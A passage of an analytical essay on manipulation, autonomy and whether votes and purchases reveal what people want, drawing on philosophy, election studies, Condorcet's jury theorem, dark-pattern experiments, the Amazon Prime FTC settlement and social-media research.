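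Mele's theory relies less on what the person would say. In the version that Weimer reports, a value is not authentically hers if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life, and as a result practically can't shed it. Both are true of the brainwashed twin. Mele also showed that a person can acquire a desire autonomously and later no longer have it autonomously. In his example, an addiction specialist called Alice carefully decides to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving. This matters for any product that people choose freely and then can't give up.

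### The regress

Christman's tests rely on a person's reflection, but her parents, schools and newspapers helped form the standards she reflects with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), critics conclude that these standards must themselves be tested against further standards, and so on without end. Galen Strawson used a similar regress to argue that free action is impossible.

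*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes a structural response, which it associates with Frankfurt, from the procedural response of Christman and Mele. Frankfurt requires a person to identify wholeheartedly with her desire, but thorough indoctrination can make her identify wholeheartedly with the desires it instilled. Christman objects similarly to theories that require only coherence among a person's desires, because an entire life can be "coherently" manipulated. He and Mele therefore require that nothing distorted the person's reflection on her desires. This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide what counts as distortion.

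The regress is fatal only if a good standard has to be one that nobody else shaped, and no such standard exists. It matters instead whether a person can use her standards to discover mistakes, including those of the people who taught her. A bank may teach its clerks arithmetic purely for its own benefit, but they can still use it to work out that the bank has underpaid them. People can discover mistakes in their beliefs well, because they can check them against facts that the teacher doesn't control. They can do this fairly well for tastes too, by trying the alternatives and seeing whether they like them.

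Judging a preference by its origin works badly for basic values. If a daughter was taught from childhood that obedience is the highest virtue, and still approves of it after careful reflection, an outsider who thinks she is mistaken is relying on values that he also picked up somewhere. It would be rash to declare her incompetent because of how she acquired hers. The encyclopedia distinguishes ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves, from the basic autonomy that protects people against having others run their lives, and holds that a plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults. A standard that nobody could meet would not help anyone decide whose choices to respect.

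### If no choice is free

Harari's attack on the two slogans starts from the claim that free will is a myth. If every choice has causes that the chooser didn't choose, then perhaps no choice is free, and one might infer that no choice has authority. But that inference would apply equally to voters who had never seen a campaign advertisement and to the experts who might replace them. It would also make the hacking of humans irrelevant, since people's choices had causes long before anyone had the data or computers to exploit them.

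We can't distinguish manipulated choices from others just by asking whether they were caused, any more than we could distinguish the fox from the dancer that way. A correct thermometer reading has causes, as does the reading of the thermometer with a candle under it. Even if Strawson is right and nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, a voter who has weighed the relevant facts is still a better guide to what she wants than one who has read a half-truth. Harari's premise may be useful as a warning, because someone who believes that nothing causes her choices has little reason to look for people who are trying to cause them. But his conclusion about authority requires a narrower premise, about causes that exploit people.

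Step (3) of the argument against deference was that a manipulated choice does not show what people want and know to be good. A defensible version is roughly that if someone chose as she did only because others exploited a flaw in her reasoning or attention, her choice is poor evidence of what she wants on the matter they misled her about. If a hungry man was already on his way to the baker when he saw a manipulative advertisement for bread, the advertisement does not make his purchase weaker evidence that he wanted bread. And a voter persuaded by a half-truth to support leaving a trade agreement may still have shown quite reliably that she cares about her job, even though she was wrong about which vote would protect it.

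The viewers who re-elected the president are a harder case. Some would have voted against him had they known about the closed clinics, and the narrower premise covers them. Others have watched his broadcasts since childhood and would vote for him even if they knew all the facts, because they have learned to value order above everything else. We may well suspect that he taught them this for his own benefit. But to discount their votes on the same grounds, we would have to say what they would have valued if they had reasoned soundly, and no theory of autonomy settles that.

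## How well do voters judge, and do their errors cancel out?

A majority can be right even when most of the people in it are guessing. If the guessers split evenly, their votes cancel out, and the few who know something decide the result. Condorcet's reason for trusting popular choice can therefore hold even when many voters are ignorant, but it fails when their errors lean the same way, as a manipulator tries to make them do.

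### What voters know

In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter explained why sensible people might vote badly. According to Piano's *What is “Schumpeterianism” anyway*, Schumpeter thought people judge well about things they deal with themselves and worse as a question moves away from family and business. A grocer can have a sound view on street cleaning, but he lacks the facts to judge a treaty or a national budget and, as Downs also argued, has little reason to look for them.

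Surveys support much of this. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same Americans had given in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and 10 would have done so by chance. That is the figure you would get if three people in ten had a fixed opinion and everyone else tossed a coin each time. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on issues politicians had fought over for years.

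Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions can make people's opinions look less stable than they are. One of Converse's questions asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Someone who wants private power companies and public housing has no good answer, and may well answer differently two years later. When Achen allowed for errors of this kind, opinions looked much more stable. Even so, a single answer to a pollster is still a poor guide to what the person wants.

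In *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter collected some 2,000 factual questions about politics that pollsters had asked over half a century. Only about four in ten of the questions drew a correct answer from most respondents. Americans knew roughly as much about politics at the end of the period as they had in the 1940s, despite having spent many more years in school.

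But voters may do well enough with shortcuts, even if they don't know how long a senator serves. Arthur Lupia tested this in 1988, when Californians voted on five complicated and competing proposals about car insurance. He surveyed voters in Los Angeles as they left the polls. Those who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like the best-informed voters, while those who knew neither did not. The shortcut worked because drivers could guess what the insurers wanted. The insurers spent heavily, but the only proposal that passed was one they opposed.

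A manipulator can defeat this shortcut by hiding who paid for the campaign, for instance behind a committee with "consumers" in its name. Other shortcuts are doubtful even without manipulation. Samuel Popkin suggested that Mexican Americans had good reason to distrust President Ford in 1976 after he bit into a tamale without removing the husk. In *How smart is the American voter*, Bartels asks whether Ford really was less sensitive to their concerns than his rival Ronald Reagan, and answers that neither he nor Popkin has any idea. If shortcuts in general made up for ignorance, people who know little about politics would vote much like similar people who know a lot. Bower-Bir notes in a working paper that several studies find they don't.

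### How people would vote if they knew more

The best known of these studies is Bartels's *Uninformed votes* (1996). He used surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992, in which interviewers rated how much each respondent seemed to know about politics. For each voter, he estimated how someone of the same age, income, religion and so on would have voted if fully informed. On average, a person's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed from the informed estimate by about ten percentage points. That put actual votes about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses.

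Only some of this error cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Either bias could have decided the trade referendum.

Bartels's informed voters are statistical estimates, and people who follow politics may differ from people who don't in ways that no survey recorded. If a woman reads about politics because she already cares about taxes, her neighbour may not vote as she does after doing the same reading. So the exact figures deserve some caution. But the advantage for incumbents is plausible, since even inattentive people have usually heard of the president. That advantage matters for deference because it makes bad rulers harder to vote out.

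In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan made the stronger claim that voters make systematic errors about markets, foreigners, employment and economic progress, and that politicians win by promising policies that fit these errors. He compared the answers that about 1,500 Americans and 250 economists gave to the same questions about the economy in 1996. The public was much more likely to blame economic troubles on foreign aid, immigration or firms that cut jobs to save labour. Economists might disagree with the public because they are rich or conservative. Caplan therefore estimated what members of the public would believe if they had an economist's training but kept their own income, politics and other traits, and found that most of the gap remained.

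Caplan's method treats economists' answers as correct, but economists have sometimes had to revise them. Later research found that competition from Chinese imports had reduced employment in some American towns by more, and for longer, than most economists expected. Voters who worried about imports may have been partly right. Caplan still has a good case on questions such as foreign aid, which is such a small part of the budget that it could hardly have been holding back the economy.

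Errors about easily checked facts often follow party lines. Bartels, quoted in The American Prospect, describes a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats thought inflation had worsened under Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996 most Republicans thought the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, though it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Each group erred against the other party's president, so the errors weren't random. But they can still offset each other when the two parties are about the same size.

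### Sharks, droughts and football

Voters who want to dismiss bad rulers have to tell bad government from bad luck. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Bartels argued that voters often can't. They used the term "blind retrospection" for the way voters notice that they have suffered and punish whoever is in office. Their most famous example is from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people in the summer of 1916. That November, President Woodrow Wilson did about three percentage points worse in the four beach counties than expected from his results in the rest of the state.

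Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*, tested this result in several ways. They first matched all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in America between 1872 and 2012 with county election results. An attack lowered the president's party's vote in the county by an estimated half a point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They then reran the New Jersey analysis in 396 versions, changing, for example, which counties they counted as affected and which they left out. In 74% of the versions, the effect was not statistically significant. Finally, they compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state elections in which no shark had killed anyone. If sharks had caused the drop in New Jersey, gaps as large as the one there should have been rare in these elections, but 32% of the comparisons gave an estimate at least that large, and 27%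 were statistically significant.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that nobody had claimed that sharks usually sway elections. Unlike most shark attacks, those of 1916 emptied three-quarters of the rooms in the shore resorts at the height of the season and led people to publicly blame Wilson for failing to solve the problem. They also thought that many of the 396 versions failed to account for New Jersey's history. For example, some included Essex County, where the local Democratic boss hated Wilson and had worked against him in 1912, and others treated Hudson County's docks as swimming beaches.

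These are fair points about the first two tests, but the answer to the third is weaker. Achen and Bartels complain that Fowler and Hall don't say what else could have moved the beach counties in 1916. Fowler and Hall don't need to name another cause, because if coastal and inland counties' votes often diverge for all sorts of reasons, a three-point gap in one election is weak evidence for any particular cause. The debate continues in *Beaches or Boarding* (2026), but it would be unwise to rest much on the New Jersey case.

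Researchers have also challenged a similar finding, from an earlier study, that incumbents gained votes when the local college football team won. They explained in Good Authority that the supposed effect was larger in counties that cared less about college football, and that professional football had no effect. They concluded that the original finding was most likely a false positive.

The broader claim about blind retrospection doesn't depend on the studies of sharks and football. Achen and Bartels also studied droughts and wet spells over the whole twentieth century, and found that voters punished incumbents for them most of the time, though by very different amounts. Fowler and Hall don't address that result, but they mention a possible defence of such voters. A drought can reveal how well a government has prepared, so people who vote against it afterwards may be responding to what they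 learned. Hundreds of studies have found that voters respond to the economy, and some of what they reward or punish must be luck, though it is still unclear how much.

More recent work suggests that voters may control politicians mainly by choosing ones who share their outlook. Matsusaka (2025) compared American legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in state referendums. The results fitted this explanation and gave little support to theories in which legislators obey voters because they fear losing the next election. If that is right, blind retrospection harms representation less than Achen and Bartels feared, though the threat of dismissal would also be less useful than von Mises and Downs hoped.

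### Why a confused public can give a steady answer

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made the classic case for optimism in *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had asked repeatedly over fifty years, and found that public opinion had not changed detectably on over half of them. When it did change, it usually changed gradually or in response to an event that gave people a reason to change their minds. They accepted that individuals waver, but argued that if each person wavers around a long-run opinion, the fluctuations cancel out across a large number of people.

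This can explain why public opinion looks steadier than the opinions of individuals, but a steady opinion may still be wrong. Page and Shapiro knew this, and worried that officials could mislead the whole public at once, especially about foreign affairs.

Suppose ten people in a hundred know the right answer and the other ninety toss a coin. About 55 of the hundred will be right, so a large electorate with the same proportions will almost always choose correctly. But if something biases the coins so that they come up right only 44% of the time, fewer than 50 people will be right on average, and the majority will usually be wrong even though ten people in a hundred still know the answer.

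### The jury theorem and a small manipulation

Condorcet's theorem makes this reasoning exact. Its simplest version assumes that the question has a right answer, that voters judge independently, and that each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, where $p$ is greater than one half.

For an odd number $n$ of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

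Each term in the sum is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority. As $n$ grows, $P_n$ rises towards 1.

If 1,001 voters are each right with probability 0.52, the formula gives a correct majority about 90% of the time. If a manipulator persuades 2% of the voters who would have been right to vote the other way, about ten people, each voter's chance of being right falls to 0.52 × 0.98, or about 0.51, and the majority's falls to 73%. If the manipulator persuades 5% of them, about 26 people, each voter's chance falls below one half, to 0.494, and the majority's falls to 35%.

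The manipulator breaks even when $p(1-m)=0.5$, where $m$ is the share he turns, so

$$m = 1-\frac{0.5}{p}.$$

For $p=0.52$ this comes to about 3.8%. The percentage rises with voters' accuracy. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the manipulator has to turn 9% of those who would have been right, and at 60% nearly 17%.

A bigger electorate is safer only as long as manipulation stays below the break-even share, as the table shows for voters who start at 0.52.

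| Number of voters | Majority right, no manipulation | 2% turned | 5% turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | 97% | 12% |
| 100,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

In a large electorate, the share of correct votes is very close to each voter's probability of being right. The majority is therefore almost certainly right if that probability is 0.51 and almost certainly wrong if it is 0.494.

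The table assumes that every voter is equally competent, that the manipulator fools each of them separately, and that the question has a correct answer, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. The last assumption holds for a referendum on whether a trade agreement will raise wages, but it may not hold for a vote on whether the new town hall should be brick or stone. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that much depends on how the question is phrased, since people who say what they prefer and people who say what would be better for the country may be answering different questions.

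### When everyone relies on the same evidence

The least realistic assumption is independence. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other in the booth, but they have read the same newspapers and listened to the same ministers. If an innocent man looks exactly like a murderer filmed by a security camera, most jurors who watch the film will convict him. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they will watch the same film.

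Dietrich and Spiekermann show that a more careful definition can't fix this, because the assumptions of independence and competence hardly ever hold at the same time. If we consider only trials in which everybody has seen that film, independence holds, because the remaining differences between jurors are separate. But in those trials each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so competence fails. Across all trials, jurors are competent on average, but they tend to be right or wrong together, so independence fails.

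A more modest theorem avoids the problem. It holds the shared evidence fixed and assumes only that voters are more often competent than incompetent across the questions they face. For example, their probability of being right must be 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4, and the same must hold for every other pair of probabilities that add up to 1. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability approaches a ceiling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), this ceiling is the probability that the evidence favors the right answer, plus half the probability that it favors neither.

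Suppose the evidence voters have is helpful in 80 referendums out of 100, neutral in 5 and misleading in 15. Even an electorate of millions will be right in at most 82.5% of them. If a government can make the evidence misleading in ten of the referendums where it used to be helpful, that maximum drops to 72.5%, and adding voters won't raise it. The president who controls the broadcasters has done something like this.

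An opinion leader can have the same effect with very few followers. In a model by the statistician Philip Boland and colleagues, which Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter forms her own judgement and then, with some fixed probability, follows the leader instead. The leader is no better a judge than anyone else. If he is wrong, a voter will be right only if she ignores him and judges correctly herself. So a huge electorate remains reliable only if the probability of following him is below $1-\frac{1}{2p}$, which is also the manipulator's break-even share. If voters are right 52% of the time and each has a 4% chance of following the leader, the majority in an electorate of millions will agree with him, and so will be right only 52% of the time.

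Dietrich and Spiekermann also give a reason to think that voters won't be wrong more than half the time for long. A voter who discovers that she is usually wrong can do better by reversing her judgements. But she has to discover it first, and voters seldom find out what the other policy would have done. Anyone who hides the relevant facts from her can also hide the evidence that she was wrong last time.

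### When manipulators offset each other

In most democratic elections both sides try to manipulate voters, not just one as assumed so far. Suppose one campaign changes the votes of 5% of those who would have been right, and its rival changes the votes of 5% of those who would have been wrong. If 1,001 voters each start with a 0.52 probability of being right, that probability falls to 0.518, and the majority is right about 87% of the time, nearly as often as before.

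In general, if both sides turn the same share $m$ of the other's voters, each voter's advantage over a coin toss shrinks from $p-0.5$ to $(1-2m)(p-0.5)$. This stays positive as long as each side turns less than half of its targets, so equal manipulation weakens the majority's judgement without reversing it. Unequal manipulation can reverse it. If the first campaign still turns 5% but its rival turns only 1%, each voter's probability of being right falls just below one half.

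Opposing campaigns in American presidential elections seem fairly well matched. Gelman and King note in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections* that Michael Dukakis once led by 17 points in 1988 and lost by 8. Polls swing like this in many elections, yet political scientists can predict the results well from information available months before. One explanation is that each campaign undoes much of the other's effect, so most voters end up with the candidate they would have chosen anyway, given their party loyalties and the state of the economy. But the balance isn't perfect, and Bartels cites a study suggesting that George W. Bush owed his narrow victory in 2000 to the extra money he had for television advertisements in the last weeks.

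Rivals also can't offset each other's errors when both benefit from hiding the same thing. If both parties have promised tax cuts that the country can't afford, neither has much reason to explain the deficit. And a correction may come after the polls close, too late to undo a half-truth's effect on the vote. Schumpeter conceded that people's opinions often become shrewd in time, but he thought those in power could fool them step by step, because politics is a series of short-term situations.

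So the referendum result may have been nearly as reliable as one without manipulation, even though both campaigns used half-truths. To judge that, we would need to know how many voters each side moved and in which direction. The president's opponents, by contrast, have almost no way to sway voters, so almost nothing offsets his broadcasts.

### More heads or better ones

If shared sources limit what a majority can achieve, including people who look at a problem differently should help. The political theorist Hélène Landemore builds a case for democracy on this idea in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that an inclusive group will usually decide better than a small group of cleverer people, because discussion brings in more perspectives and voting then lets the remaining errors offset each other. Since nobody knows in advance which perspective the next problem will require, including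 everyone is the safest way to have it available.

Landemore relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), often summed up as "diversity trumps ability". They illustrated it with a computer model in which agents search for the highest number on a ring, and each agent can check only certain distances ahead. When one agent gets stuck, another that checks different distances may find a higher number. Groups of randomly chosen agents did better than groups of the best individual agents, because the best ones tended to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places.

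In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion, since they include that wherever one agent gets stuck, another can find an improvement, and that all agents recognise an improvement when they see it. She also argued that diversity wasn't why the random groups in the model won. Defenders reply that the theorem was meant only to show how different approaches can be worth more than individual skill. That is believable for people who discuss a problem, but less so for voters who each mark a ballot alone, and political opponents often disagree about what counts as an improvement. Censorship also directly undermines Landemore's case, because people who have all heard the same news have fewer perspectives to contribute.

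A more direct challenge is that when some people are much better judges than others, adding the worse judges can make a majority less reliable. This is one reason the philosopher Jason Brennan favours giving the competent more power. A majority of nine independent experts who are each right 70% of the time is right about 90% of the time, which is as good as the 1,001 voters. But experts who studied the same textbooks aren't independent either. Schumpeter also didn't think education was much protection. He described intellectuals as people who talk about everything because they understand nothing, and held them in at least as much contempt as he did voters.

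A small panel can also be corrupted by fooling only a few people. If someone fools two of the nine experts into voting the wrong way, the panel's reliability drops from 90% to 65%. Experts may well be harder to fool than most voters, but a manipulator would need to reach many thousands of people in an electorate of ten million to reduce its reliability as much.

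## How far do firms change what customers choose?

When voters' mistakes offset each other, the majority can still be right, but offsetting mistakes do little to help customers. If one person pays for a magazine she doesn't want and another misses one he would have enjoyed, the publisher sells as many copies as if neither had made a mistake, but both people are worse off. For markets, we therefore need to know how many individual choices firms change and whether customers can correct them.

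Firms can persuade people to want a product, steer them through website design, or profit from habits and social pressures that people would rather escape. Galbraith worried most about persuasion, but persuading people has proved surprisingly hard.

### Persuasion

Firms spent about $66 billion on television advertising in the United States in 2019. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimates the effect of such advertising on sales by comparing the weekly sales of 288 brands of packaged goods with the advertisements shown in each local television market. Firms advertise most where and when people are already inclined to buy, so the researchers adjusted for the seasons, the national trend and lasting differences between shops. The remaining variation in advertising depends largely on how television time is sold. Firms buy most of it in bulk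 long in advance, and pick up later slots wherever they are available or cheap. One city may therefore see more advertisements for a soup than another in a given week for reasons unrelated to how much people there want soup. As a check, the researchers compared shops on either side of the borders between television markets, and got almost the same results.

The effect of advertising on sales can be measured as an elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise, now and later, when advertising rises by 1%. In one study the median across brands was 0.014, so a typical brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. Earlier reviews of published research had put the average above 0.15, which would mean about 11% more. Those averages may have been too high because journals preferred to publish large effects and because many studies didn't allow for firms advertising where demand was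 already high. Experiments in the 1980s that randomly assigned households to see different advertisements had already found a much lower average of 0.05 for established products.

By these estimates, more than 80% of the brands lost money on the advertising they bought in an average week. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers overrate advertising, and that others fear for their jobs if their campaigns turn out not to work.

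Buying the most airtime evidently doesn't let a firm control what customers choose. Even the small effect the study found isn't all manipulation, since some viewers will have learned about a product they like. But these were well-known brands that most shoppers had already had a chance to try, and advertising may affect sales of a new medicine more than sales of a familiar soup. The study can't settle Galbraith's dispute with Hayek, because it measured what happens to one brand when that brand advertises more, while Galbraith's claim was about all advertising together.

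### Steering

Unlike an advertiser, a website designer may be able to change what people click without changing what they want. A dark pattern is an interface designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested dark patterns on almost 2,000 American adults who thought they were taking a survey about privacy. At the end, the researchers offered them an identity theft protection plan that would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. The plan didn't exist, but the participants believed their own money was at stake.

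One randomly chosen group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, and 25.8% accepted. The accept button was marked as recommended, and the only alternative was "other options". People who still wanted to decline then had to say that they did not want to protect their data and give a reason. A third group saw an aggressive version, which also made people who declined sit through several screens of information and then answer a confusingly worded question. In that group, 41.9% accepted.

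Since the groups were otherwise alike, about 11 in every 100 people in each would have taken the plan if asked plainly. So at least 73% of the acceptances in the aggressive group, and at least 56% in the mild group, came from people who would otherwise have declined. Raising the monthly fee from about $9 to about $39 made no significant difference, which is hard to explain if people were weighing whether the plan was worth the money.

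The aggressive version annoyed people, but the mild one did not, and the mild one worked especially well on people with less education. A firm that wants to keep its reputation therefore has good reason to choose mild dark patterns. In a further experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act at once did not work. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a browser extension to vary how websites asked for consent to cookies, and similarly found that hiding the options behind an extra click had the largest effect, while purely visual tricks had smaller ones. But people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns, so many of those who accepted with them would have done so anyway.

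In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues asked people to make their settings on a video-streaming site as private as possible. Common dark patterns still led many of them to give up information. This weakens the fair objection that people finishing a survey have little reason to concentrate, and that those who really care will protect themselves. A stronger objection is that these experiments measured a single click. A real customer who signs up by mistake will see the charge on her bank statement and can cancel, unless the firm makes that difficult too.

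### The case of Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime, a subscription that offers free delivery and other benefits, is a real counterpart to the invented streaming service that takes one tap to join and a telephone call to leave. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon used confusing screens to enrol customers without their knowledge and made cancelling complicated so that they would stay. In documents that emerged before the trial, people at Amazon described "subscription driving" as "a bit of a shady world" and called leading customers into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

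In a partial ruling on 17 September 2025, the court found that Amazon had broken a federal law on online sales by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the important terms, according to the settlement order reproduced by OpenClassActions. The jury trial began five days later. *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, reports that the parties settled on the trial's fourth day.

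Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case over Prime enrollment, with $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. It also agreed to add a clear button for declining Prime and remove one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping" (TV Technology, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case*). Amazon did not admit wrongdoing (B99.9 FM, *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case over Prime enrollment*), and a spokesman said that the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (PBS, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*).

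The FTC has not proved everything it alleged. Amazon settled before a jury decided whether it meant to trap people, and firms sometimes settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. But the court ruled on the billing details, and the internal remarks are the kind of evidence that can show a firm welcomed its customers' mistakes, as Christiano's objective manipulation requires.

The settlement was meant to compensate an estimated 35 million people for unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. Some of them will have joined Prime happily and then struggled to leave, so the figure is not a count of people who never wanted it. Amazon also has many millions of members who are glad to belong, and their payments look the same as payments from people who don't know they have joined.

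### Habit

Someone can open an app meaning to look for ten minutes and stay for two hours without being misled. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment designed to measure how much of this use people would rather avoid. About 2,000 American adults installed software that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

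For three weeks the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, its members were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the other participants, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

Another random group could set a daily limit for each app, and the software would block the app once the limit was reached. Although nobody paid them to, 89% set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. People who would pay to be blocked from an app evidently don't think all the time they spend on it is well spent.

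Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of how people decide when to pick up the phone. They concluded that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, so fewer people would probably use such a feature if they had to find it in a menu. The experiment also didn't vary the design of the apps, so it measured how much time people would rather not spend on them, but not how much of that time the firms had caused. The firms may be only partly responsible, just as a crisp manufacturer is only partly responsible when people eat more than they mean to. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury did find Meta and Google negligent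 in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, but thousands of similar suits are still pending.

The 31% figure also depends on a debatable philosophical assumption, that a person knows what she wants when she sets the limit and is failing when she later wants another half hour. But plans can be mistaken too, as when someone starts a diet that is too strict. The participants' results give only modest support for siding with the planner. Those paid to cut down reported less compulsive use and better concentration, but the effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. The better argument for siding with the planner is that she chose the limits herself and could have set none, so nobody else had to decide how much was too much.

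People can overuse a product and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and the benefit of a single platform to its users at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. Those figures are rough, but they suggest that someone's last hour on an app may be poor evidence of what they want, even if their having the app is good evidence.

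### Social pressure

Even having a social media account is harder to interpret than it looks. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The researchers would then draw an amount at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. This rewards honesty, because students who asked for too much could miss an offer they would have liked, and those who asked for too little could get one they regretted.

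Users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram, so by the usual standards of economics they valued both highly. The researchers then asked about all participating students at the university, including the respondent, leaving the platform for four weeks. On average, users would pay $24 for this to happen with TikTok and $6 with Instagram.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
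|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

People can rationally use a platform they wish didn't exist. A student may prefer that no one use TikTok in the evening, but would rather be on it with her friends than be the only one off it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying among users who wished the platform gone. Bursztyn and colleagues call such a product a market trap. They found no sign of one when they asked about map apps, so the students weren't simply expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies.

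The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Slightly more than half of Instagram's users would rather have kept it, and the average valuation is negative only because those who wanted it gone felt more strongly. 60% of TikTok's users would rather have had a month without it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. A month off may appeal to people who wouldn't want to lose it for good. College students also spend much of their time with the same people, which probably makes being left out worse for them.

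Social media may not be the only example. In an earlier version of the research, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked buyers of luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex whether they would prefer a world without those brands, and 44% said yes. Among iPhone owners, 91% would have preferred Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, so these figures deserve less weight than the experiment.

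People can be trapped into using a product because their friends use it, even if no firm manipulates them, though a firm can make the trap harder to escape. iPhones, for example, show messages from other makes of phone in green bubbles, so everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't have an iPhone. Better information or easier cancellation wouldn't free anyone from such a trap. Each student's choice shows whether she wants TikTok given that her friends have it, but not whether she wants TikTok to exist, which is more like the question a voter answers. Buchanan's man who votes for prohibition and keeps visiting his bootlegger may therefore be consistent, if he drinks because his friends do.

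### Does competition help?

Defenders of the market reply that most mistakes don't last. A shopper who dislikes a soup doesn't buy it again, one who gets a faulty kettle sends it back, and a firm that disappoints its customers loses them to a rival. This reply works for many purchases. It may also help explain why television advertising does so little to increase sales of packaged goods, which people buy often and can judge for themselves.

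The economists Akerlof and Shiller argued in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition also rewards firms for exploiting weaknesses. By "phishing" they mean getting people to do things that serve the phisherman and not the target. Akerlof told the IMF in a 2015 interview that investors are always looking for unusual profits, and some will find them in our weaknesses. The result is a "phishing equilibrium", in which no such opportunity remains. The book's example is the cinnamon-bun chain Cinnabon, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Phools and Their Money*. If its founders hadn't found a way to tempt passers-by, someone else would have had a similar idea sooner or later. In ProMarket's *Robert J. Shiller on Competition and Phishing*, Shiller says that competition makes phishing worse.

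Suppose two streaming services each need $10 a month for every person who watches. One lets people cancel with a tap and charges $10. The other makes cancelling difficult, so it can charge $8 and collect the remaining $2 per viewer from people who have stopped watching. New customers compare the prices and choose the cheaper service. The honest firm can advertise how easy it is to cancel, but the people who would benefit most don't expect to forget to do it, so the firm eventually has to copy its rival or shrink.

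In this example, competition drives the price down, and attentive customers get a bargain at the expense of forgetful ones. *Phorced to phish*, a formal analysis of such markets, likewise finds that phishing can have surprising benefits for consumers. But when someone pays for a subscription she has forgotten, her payment isn't evidence that she wants it, even though it makes other people's subscriptions cheaper.

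Akerlof and Shiller probably exaggerate how reliably firms find our weaknesses. If most brands in the television study were wasting money on advertising, businesses are not that good at finding profits. Online firms may do better, since they can test designs on millions of people and keep whatever works. Firms can also make money by helping people with their weaknesses. For example, the market for apps that limit screen time has grown considerably since Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment. But these apps sell to people who know they have a problem, and the participants in that experiment consistently underestimated their future social media use. A firm can profit from that kind of mistake for a long time before competition corrects it.

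### Which purchases still show what people want?

A purchase is good evidence when the customer knows from experience what she is getting and could easily have bought something else or nothing. Most supermarket purchases meet both conditions, despite advertising. So do purchases of white bread from the baker who finds it tasteless, because his customers eat it every day and keep coming back.

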